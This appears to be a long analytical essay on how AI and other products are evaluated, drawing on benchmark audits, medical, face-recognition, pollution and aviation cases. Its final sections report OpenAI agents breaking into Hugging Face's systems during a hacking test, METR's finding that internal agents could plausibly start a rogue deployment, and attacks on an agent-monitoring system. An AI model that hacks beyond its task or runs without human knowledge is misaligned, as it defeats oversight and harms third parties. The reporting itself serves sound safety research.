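| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 |
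| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30 | 38 | 14 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

As with FrontierMath, the models' overall ranking hardly changed. But if a regulator had set a limit at 40%, one model would have exceeded it on the original test and three on the revised one. Alibaba had an interest in the result because it makes the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals. The team published its revisions, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check them.

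The original exam still contained many errors after its questions had been public and under scrutiny for a year and a half. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, examine 98 of the exam's physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists found that the question or the official answer was faulty in 86 cases, the grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was really wrong in eight. With the faulty questions excluded, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores come from different sets of questions, so some of the rise may reflect which questions remained. The audit also covered only failures, so it would have missed any question on which the model's wrong answer matched a wrong official answer.

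The same audit included CritPt, a physics test with public questions but withheld answers, so the auditors derived their own answers for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol's reported score was 32%. Graded against the auditors' answers, it scored 83% on those 56, with the questions unchanged. Ansari and colleagues think most of the gap reflects how the two evaluations were carried out, not flaws in the questions. Without access to the official answers, outsiders can suspect mistakes and publish a rival score, but they cannot show which official answers are wrong.

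### Comparing the two tests

The sealed test, FrontierMath, and the public one, Humanity's Last Exam, were about equally faulty. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath. The Yale audit of Humanity's Last Exam found faults in 86 of 202 text-only physics questions, or 43%, and it checked only those the model kept failing. Zhai and colleagues repaired 46% of the exam, but that includes questions in which only the explanation of the answer was wrong, which doesn't affect scores. Neither sealing a test nor planning to publish it seems to make its authors more careful.

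The two tests differ more clearly in how soon people knew about the mistakes. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam admitted a double-digit disagreement rate early on, and an outside company challenged them within six months. FrontierMath's published error estimates stayed at or below 10% for about a year and a half, and outsiders had no way to dispute them.

The sealed test was easier to correct once its owner had found the problem. Epoch went from a public warning to a corrected test in a month, and it alone could decide what the new version was. Humanity's Last Exam has several competing corrections, from FutureHouse, Alibaba and the Yale team. Its organisers have promised a regularly updated edition, but researchers were still testing models on the original questions in September 2026.

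This comparison includes only one test of each kind, and the two differ in more than openness. They cover different subjects, their owners recruited and paid contributors differently, and their auditors used different definitions of an error. Insiders also found many of the flaws in both. The comparison suggests that publishing questions helps users learn sooner that a test is unreliable, but it does not show that publication gets the official version corrected sooner.

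### A hospital checks a commercial model

An outsider tested a model that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells to hospitals. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had both developed and validated the model, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it with little independent evidence that it worked.

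*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The researchers measured the chance that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 50% on this measure is no better than guessing. Epic's documents gave figures between 76% and 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

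Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. But in October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before use. It also made the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the old model could score well by "predicting" what the staff already knew.

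The results came from a single hospital system, and some of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. But the order of events suggests that outside criticism mattered. The Michigan team had the model's predictions, the patients' outcomes and the freedom to publish, so it did not need the model's code. Other customers held similar records and could have found the mistake sooner if more of them had looked.

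### When the regulator knew more than the journals

For antidepressants, the central evaluator had better evidence than the open literature, which was misleading. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, good and bad, but does not have to publish them all in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records with the published literature for 74 trials of 12 drugs.

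The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared in a form that agreed with the FDA's judgement. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. On average, the published articles overstated the drugs' effect by about a third.

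Journal readers, however many there were, could not have found flaws in trials they didn't know existed. The correction depended on an agency having the legal power to collect all the evidence and then releasing it. Turner's team used FDA reviews, some posted on the agency's website and others released through freedom-of-information requests. The FDA approved the first of these drugs in 1987, so for some of them the misleading picture had lasted about twenty years while the government held a correct record.

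Every drug still beat a placebo when Turner's team used the complete record, so on this evidence the FDA's approvals were not false passes. Selective publication harmed doctors and patients who overestimated the drugs' benefit. Selective system cards could mislead readers about AI models in the same way. A government body with the power to demand every result, including failed runs, could see what the cards left out. The public would benefit fully only if the government later released its reviews.

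### AI reviewers and sealed tests

Until recently, the main weakness of a sealed test was that it was hard to find enough people competent to check it. A specialist might need hours or days to check one FrontierMath problem, and the test's owner had to trust each specialist to keep the problem secret. AI models can now attempt every problem many times, and people can recheck the answer key wherever several strong models agree on a different answer.

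Models' stated confidence may also help identify flawed questions. Zhai and colleagues found that it rose by 2 to 11 percentage points after experts repaired badly worded questions, so unusually low confidence can be a sign of a flaw. Sometimes a model's answer points out the flaw directly. Ballon and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 asked for the diagram missing from an Omni-MATH problem, and the automated grader marked the response wrong. An evaluator can find such cases in its own logs without showing any questions to outsiders.

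These methods weaken the argument that only a crowd can find the errors, but they have limits. Epoch's AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems, but the final count after human review was 42%, so the human reviewers seem to have found defects that the AI had missed or treated as minor. Models trained on similar material may also give the same wrong answer, in which case adding more of them helps little. For tests of dangerous abilities, the best reviewers are often the developers' own models, and using one through the developer's servers means sending the developer the secret questions.

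The evaluator must also choose to look for mistakes. Epoch did so voluntarily and announced the result, though it was embarrassing. A body whose reputation depends on never having been wrong might not run such a review, or might not publish what it found. Later reviews are needed even when people vet a test at the start, since auditors found further defects in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that experts had already screened. We can't calculate *p* from these cases because nobody knows how many flaws remain, but researchers could estimate it by planting known flaws in a test and counting how many each kind of evaluator finds.

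## Blind spots that every system shares

Before writing any questions, an evaluator decides which hazards to look for, whose faces or medical records to include, which languages to test in and how to score the results. A mistake in these choices does more damage than a wrong answer key, which spoils only one question. If a single evaluator tests every product, its blind spots apply to all of them. The US framework covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't assess any model for biological weapons risks. An evaluator that works only in English misses failures in other languages in every product it examines. Some governments' institutes have begun to address this limit with joint multilingual tests.

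### Ten products with the same flaw

Suppose ten companies' products share a dangerous flaw, perhaps because the companies trained them on similar data, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of using methods that cannot detect it. In one arrangement, a single evaluator tests all ten products. In the other, ten independent evaluators test one each.

| | One evaluator | Ten independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
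| Expected number of false passes | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all ten products pass | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that at least one product passes | 20% | 89% |
| Chance that at least one evaluator detects the flaw | 80% | almost 100% |

The single evaluator catches the flaw in every product or in none. The ten evaluators will usually let one, two or three products through, and the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

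Which arrangement is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of unsafe products. If each unsafe product does the same amount of damage, the expected damage is the same under both. If the damage is much worse when all the products fail together, for instance because hospitals have no sound product to switch to, ten evaluators are better. But if one unsafe product is enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone release a pathogen, the single evaluator is safer, because the chance that at least one unsafe product is approved is 20% instead of 89%.

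Ten evaluators can overcome this disadvantage if they share their findings. About eight of them will have detected the flaw, and once they describe it, the others can look for it too. If each evaluator keeps its findings confidential, the remaining flawed products stay on the market. The advantage of having many evaluators therefore depends partly on openness, at least among the evaluators.

### The cost of more evaluators

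Several evaluators can also test the same product, which makes a false pass less likely but a false alarm more likely. Suppose five independent evaluators each wrongly flag 5% of safe products, and any one flag blocks release. A safe product then clears all five 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time, so the evaluators block about 23% of safe products.

A regulator can reduce this drawback by requiring more than one alarm. In the table, each evaluator still has a 20% chance of missing a real flaw.

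| Rule | Unsafe products passed | Safe products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 5% |
| Five evaluators, one alarm blocks | 0.03% | 23% |
| Five evaluators, two alarms block | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Five evaluators, three alarms block | 5.8% | 0.1% |

With a threshold of two or three alarms, five evaluators make fewer errors of both kinds than one. But the regulator must sometimes overrule an evaluator that is right. If only one evaluator tests the system in Swahili, for example, no other will confirm its alarm about a failure in that language. The regulator can treat such a case differently if it can read the reasons for the alarm, but this is hard when evaluators submit only verdicts.

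All these figures assume that the evaluators err independently. If there is even a 1% chance that all ten evaluators in the first example share the blind spot, the chance that all ten products pass rises from one in ten million to about one in a hundred.

### Who was missing from the face tests

Central evaluators can have blind spots, as NIST's work on face analysis shows. In 2015 NIST published a report on software that classifies faces as male or female. The report used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. A set of test photographs that NIST released the same year was designed to be geographically diverse, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

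They assembled a different set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. In spring 2017 the two researchers ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but the products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

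Poor image quality did not fully explain the difference. The South African photographs had similar resolution to the European ones and showed people of many skin types. In that subset, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces each product misclassified.

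| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 6.6 |
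| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 8.7 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the audit results, and the other two companies took about six months. The systems improved most for the group the audit had highlighted. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, did about as badly in 2018 as the audited companies had the year before.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that the audit changed the products. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's error rates in 2017, so those may have been improving too. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, but the 2018 paper described how to rebuild the set, so a developer could have tuned its software to similar pictures. IBM's own replication gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, because IBM counted only answers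 in which its software was more than 99% confident.

### What the central programme added

*Gender Shades* covered a handful of products and one task, guessing a person's gender. Police and border officers instead use face recognition to decide whether two photographs show the same person. A good test of this requires many pictures of the same people, and governments hold most of the suitable ones.

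NIST has tested face recognition algorithms since long before *Gender Shades*. Developers submit compiled software, so they don't have to reveal their source code. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, from sources such as visa applications and police records. It publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

In December 2019, 22 months after *Gender Shades* became public, NIST reported on demographic differences in 189 algorithms, which it had tested on more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. When comparing pairs of photographs, many algorithms mistook two different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. African American women often had the highest rate of these errors. Some algorithms from China did not have this problem with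 East Asian faces, which suggests that developers' choices, such as their training data, were at least partly responsible.

Outsiders had asked a question that the central evaluator, NIST, had answered poorly. NIST then answered it for most of the industry, which no small team could have done. Openness also helped. NIST had published its list of countries, so Buolamwini and Gebru could criticise the choice.

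NIST split the programme in two in 2023. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation measures how well software identifies people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers tasks such as estimating a person's age. NIST also extended its demographic measurements to algorithms that developers submitted after the 2019 report.

### Why a better shared method can give worse results

A supporter of centralisation may reply that the best evaluator should test everything, since a weaker second evaluator would only add errors. Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem called "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety.

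Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's next choice, when its own evaluator might have spotted a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

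"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. It proves that, under two fairly natural conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators than if both used the algorithm.

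The result applies to safety evaluation only by analogy, since hiring firms compete for candidates while two evaluators can both approve the same product. Still, the most accurate method for one evaluator may not be the best for all of them to share, because repeating a method also repeats its mistakes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on how much a shared source of advice can reduce overall welfare in another model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

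### AI judges make the same mistakes

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. An evaluator might hope to avoid shared blind spots by choosing a judge from a different company or by using a panel of judges. Several teams have measured how much this helps.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without access to the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

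Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had erred at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their developers differed, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. The models in both studies are now old, but if the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes and have a larger proportion of them in common.

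A panel of judges with shared errors provides less information than its size suggests. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel provides about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the equivalent number above 2.6.

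All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge.

People share mistakes too, but apparently fewer of them. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges. This comparison may be biased in people's favour, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

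Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If their individual error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *r*, that probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

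The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. With checks that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But 8.9% of false claims were still accepted by both checkers, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and a second version of the method showed no improvement. Making each checker more accurate can therefore matter more than making the two different.

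Agreement among evaluators can also hide a bias they share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements removes most of the random variation, so the panel looks far more certain than a single evaluator, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that an error common to all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone without further assumptions about how the judges err. Without those assumptions, the scores have to be compared with evidence from outside the panel, such as accident records or cases with known answers.

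### Do the evaluators share an outlook?

The same objection applies to organisations. Ten evaluators may use the same software, hire from the same few companies, depend on the same donors and worry about the same dangers. An undetected fault in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, could affect every evaluator that uses it.

In 2026 this became a political dispute in the United States, much of it about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regarded the existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also singled out people at METR, a non-profit evaluator, for their ties to effective altruism.

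METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating models.

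*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) made a broader case against the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring on members' boards and staff lists. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another research organisation. Bak-Coleman also traced much of the organisations' growth to money from effective altruists. The Forum has a written standard for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that the standard overlooks recent employment and is lenient about family and friends.

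*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, compared the evaluators to "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Part of its evidence was that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, but an executive's views on immigration don't show whether METR's tests miss a hazard.

The critics have combined two complaints. One is that evaluators may go easy on companies where their friends or spouses work, or where they may later work themselves. The other is that evaluators with similar training and beliefs may overlook the same things, however honest they are. Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce the first problem but do little about the second. Two evaluators with no connection to any AI company could still both neglect a hazard because their colleagues and donors consider it unimportant.

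The evidence for shared blind spots is much weaker than the evidence for shared staff and funding. None of these critics compared the evaluators' results to see whether they had missed the same flaws. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, came closer when he told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models write insecure code or how much their responses vary. Booz Allen sells its own evaluations, so it has an interest in finding fault with others, but people can check his claim against published tests.

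If the errors of the Forum's twelve members were as closely correlated as those of Kohli's AI judges, the twelve would count as about 2.3 independent evaluators. More than one evaluator would still help. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, two evaluators that each miss 20% of flaws, with the same correlation of 0.39, would both miss a given flaw about 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent and 20% if they were identical. If either could block a release, and each raised a false alarm about 5% of safe products, together they would block about 8% of safe products.

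Putting a single government body in charge would not by itself bring in new perspectives, because it would have to recruit from the same small field. An evaluator from outside that field would probably add more than another from within it. Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis systems on a different set of faces, and Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. Both teams could do this without permission from the companies whose systems they tested, though few outsiders have comparable access to an unreleased AI model.

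## Who pays, appoints and can silence the evaluator

An evaluator that finds a danger may omit it from its report or understate it because someone who wants a favourable verdict has power over the evaluator. The company under evaluation may choose and pay the evaluator. It may also control access to the system, which lets it deny future access to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Or a government may control the evaluator's budget, staff and publications.

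If contracts are confidential, outsiders can't see whether a company approached three evaluators and hired the most lenient. If an evaluator negotiates the wording of its report with the company in private, outsiders can't see what it dropped to stay on good terms. And if a government body publishes nothing, they can't see whether officials overruled its staff.

### Why a monopoly certifier would reveal little

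*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier paid by the sellers it tests. The certifier never lies. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and decides whether to pay. Buyers then offer what they expect the product to be worth.

Suppose that products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely.

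1. If the certifier publishes exact values, only sellers of good products will pay. Its best fee is 25. At that price the better half of the sellers buy certificates, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market.
2. If it instead certifies every product whose seller pays, and reveals nothing else, buyers value a certified product at the average, which is 50.
3. Buyers treat a product without a certificate as worthless, since they suspect that its seller has something to hide.
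4. Every seller will therefore pay up to 50 for a certificate, and the certifier earns four times as much as it would by publishing the values.

The certificate contains no information, yet every seller needs it. If some products are worse than useless to buyers, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product is one of them. A profit-seeking monopolist would therefore publish a pass or fail with no score, though an evaluator may also do this for better reasons.

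Competition can end this arrangement. If a rival evaluator offers to publish exact values for a lower fee, the sellers with the best products switch to it. That lowers the average quality of the remaining sellers' products, so the next best sellers switch too, and the process repeats. Lizzeri found conditions under which competition leads to full disclosure.

The model assumes that testing is free and always accurate, that the certifier keeps to its announced rule and takes no bribes, and that buyers understand the rule and want quality. The last assumption is the weakest for AI safety, because the victims of an unsafe AI system may never have bought it, and some customers prefer a system with weaker safeguards. The model also barely applies to a body like the US National Security Agency, which doesn't sell certificates. It does give a reason to distrust a private monopoly that publishes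 only verdicts, but no reason to expect competition to help when customers want a lenient evaluator.

### Auditors whom the polluters did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator's help, that tested an alternative across 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

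Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, while the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reductions.

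Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them. Since the auditors' skill and character were the same under both, this suggests that being hired by the factory caused the false reports. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also involved measurements that a second technician could repeat within weeks. Evaluators of frontier AI can repeat a benchmark, but they have no comparable way to check a judgement that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control.

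The experiment is most interesting for the dispute about evaluation because the auditors became more honest even though their reports went to the regulator and not to the public. The regulator also kept many private auditors instead of using a single evaluator, and centralised only their assignment, their payment and the re-checks.

### Customers who shop for a pass

Vehicle owners in New York State can choose which garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Where garages can't compete much on price, new ones seemed to use leniency to win business. The study did not assign competitors to garages at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods may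 explain part of the pattern. However, the loss of customers after a failed test is consistent with drivers choosing garages they expected to pass their cars.

There were many garages, but each car needed a pass from only one. In the earlier example, any of five independent evaluators could block release, and although each missed 20% of flaws, together they let through only 0.03% of unsafe products. If the company can instead try each evaluator in turn until one approves, an unsafe product gets through 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the time. Confidentiality makes this easier, because the fifth evaluator may not know that the first four rejected the product.

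Medical devices are a less clear case. In the European Union, manufacturers of higher-risk devices choose and pay a private organisation, called a notified body, and approval by any notified body opens the whole EU market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides. *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the EU market between 2005 and 2010. Of those approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjustment for differences between the devices, the rate was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in the EU (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

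Competition among notified bodies is only one possible explanation:

- Manufacturers decided where to apply first and may have taken their less proven devices to Europe.
- The US demanded more evidence that high-risk devices worked, so a stricter standard could account for the gap even if a single European agency had applied the European rules.
- When a device reached Europe first, European patients were the first to reveal its faults, and the manufacturer could fix them before applying in the US.

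The study also did not measure the harm to American patients who waited for a good device. Doctors had little evidence to check under either system. The researchers found published results of the main trials for only 49% of the devices they classed as major innovations.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

A single official evaluator can also depend on the company it evaluates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it delegates much of the checking to people on the manufacturer's payroll, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, faulty data from one sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

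In its 2019 report *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, concluded that the FAA's staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The staff had received information about the system in fragments, and Boeing had made it more powerful during development.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, further examines the pressures on the delegates. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences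 of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, so ending delegation would not by itself have made the agency independent.

The survey could have warned outsiders two years before the first crash, but they learned of it only through the investigations that followed. Other countries' regulators were also a weak safeguard, because they had largely relied on the FAA's certification. They became more useful after the second crash, when they made their own decisions. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU's regulator did so on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. At the end of 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could serve as a delegate and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with delegates' work.

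### METR's pilot with four AI companies

METR takes no compensation for its assessments of AI developers, although it accepts free access to their models. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its weak point is that it can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI agents internally. The aim was to judge whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process:

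1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it had approved some, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.
4. METR wrote one public report about all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response, but none of them had a right to approve the text.

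Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The change seems to have mattered, because METR published a finding that no company would have chosen to publicise. Agents inside these companies, it found, plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, though not one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down.

METR disclosed that the companies in its pilot could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It flagged a cut only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed and ran the pilot. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that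 had little bearing on the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

One would expect these omissions from an evaluator that wants to be invited back. If publishing a finding carries a risk *q* of losing access, and the evaluator values that access at *V*, it will publish only findings that it thinks are worth more than *qV*. It will therefore publish serious findings but omit minor ones. But evaluators often discover serious problems by putting minor ones together, which readers can't do if they never see the minor ones. The missing comparisons are a larger loss, because they would have put pressure on whichever company was doing worst.

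The right to withdraw silently could also bias the results. A company that dislikes its private report has the most reason to withdraw, and readers cannot tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part. If this happened often, the published assessments would make the industry look safer than it is. METR offered this right to get companies to join an untested process, and the pilot might not have happened without it.

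Relying on AI companies for access has not entirely stopped METR from reporting problems with their systems. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. It had published similar work on Anthropic's system in March.

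An older arrangement shows how an evaluator can limit the damage from redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its risk report with and without the planned redactions and invited public comment on them. METR assessed what kind of information they removed, whether it accepted Anthropic's reasons, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. It found them small, justified on balance and clearly marked. Readers still had to trust METR's assessment, but did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of some of the missing evidence.

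### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to seven questions for the investigation, about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the nature of the hacking test contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not examine the matters on which OpenAI had most to lose: how well its safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated, whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate, and a later episode in which agents compromised its infrastructure.

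OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its premises and later invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of that sample, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a much simpler search. The investigators then traced 100 random messages between agents to their senders and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator can use a check like this to find out whether a company has handed over all the evidence or a flattering selection.

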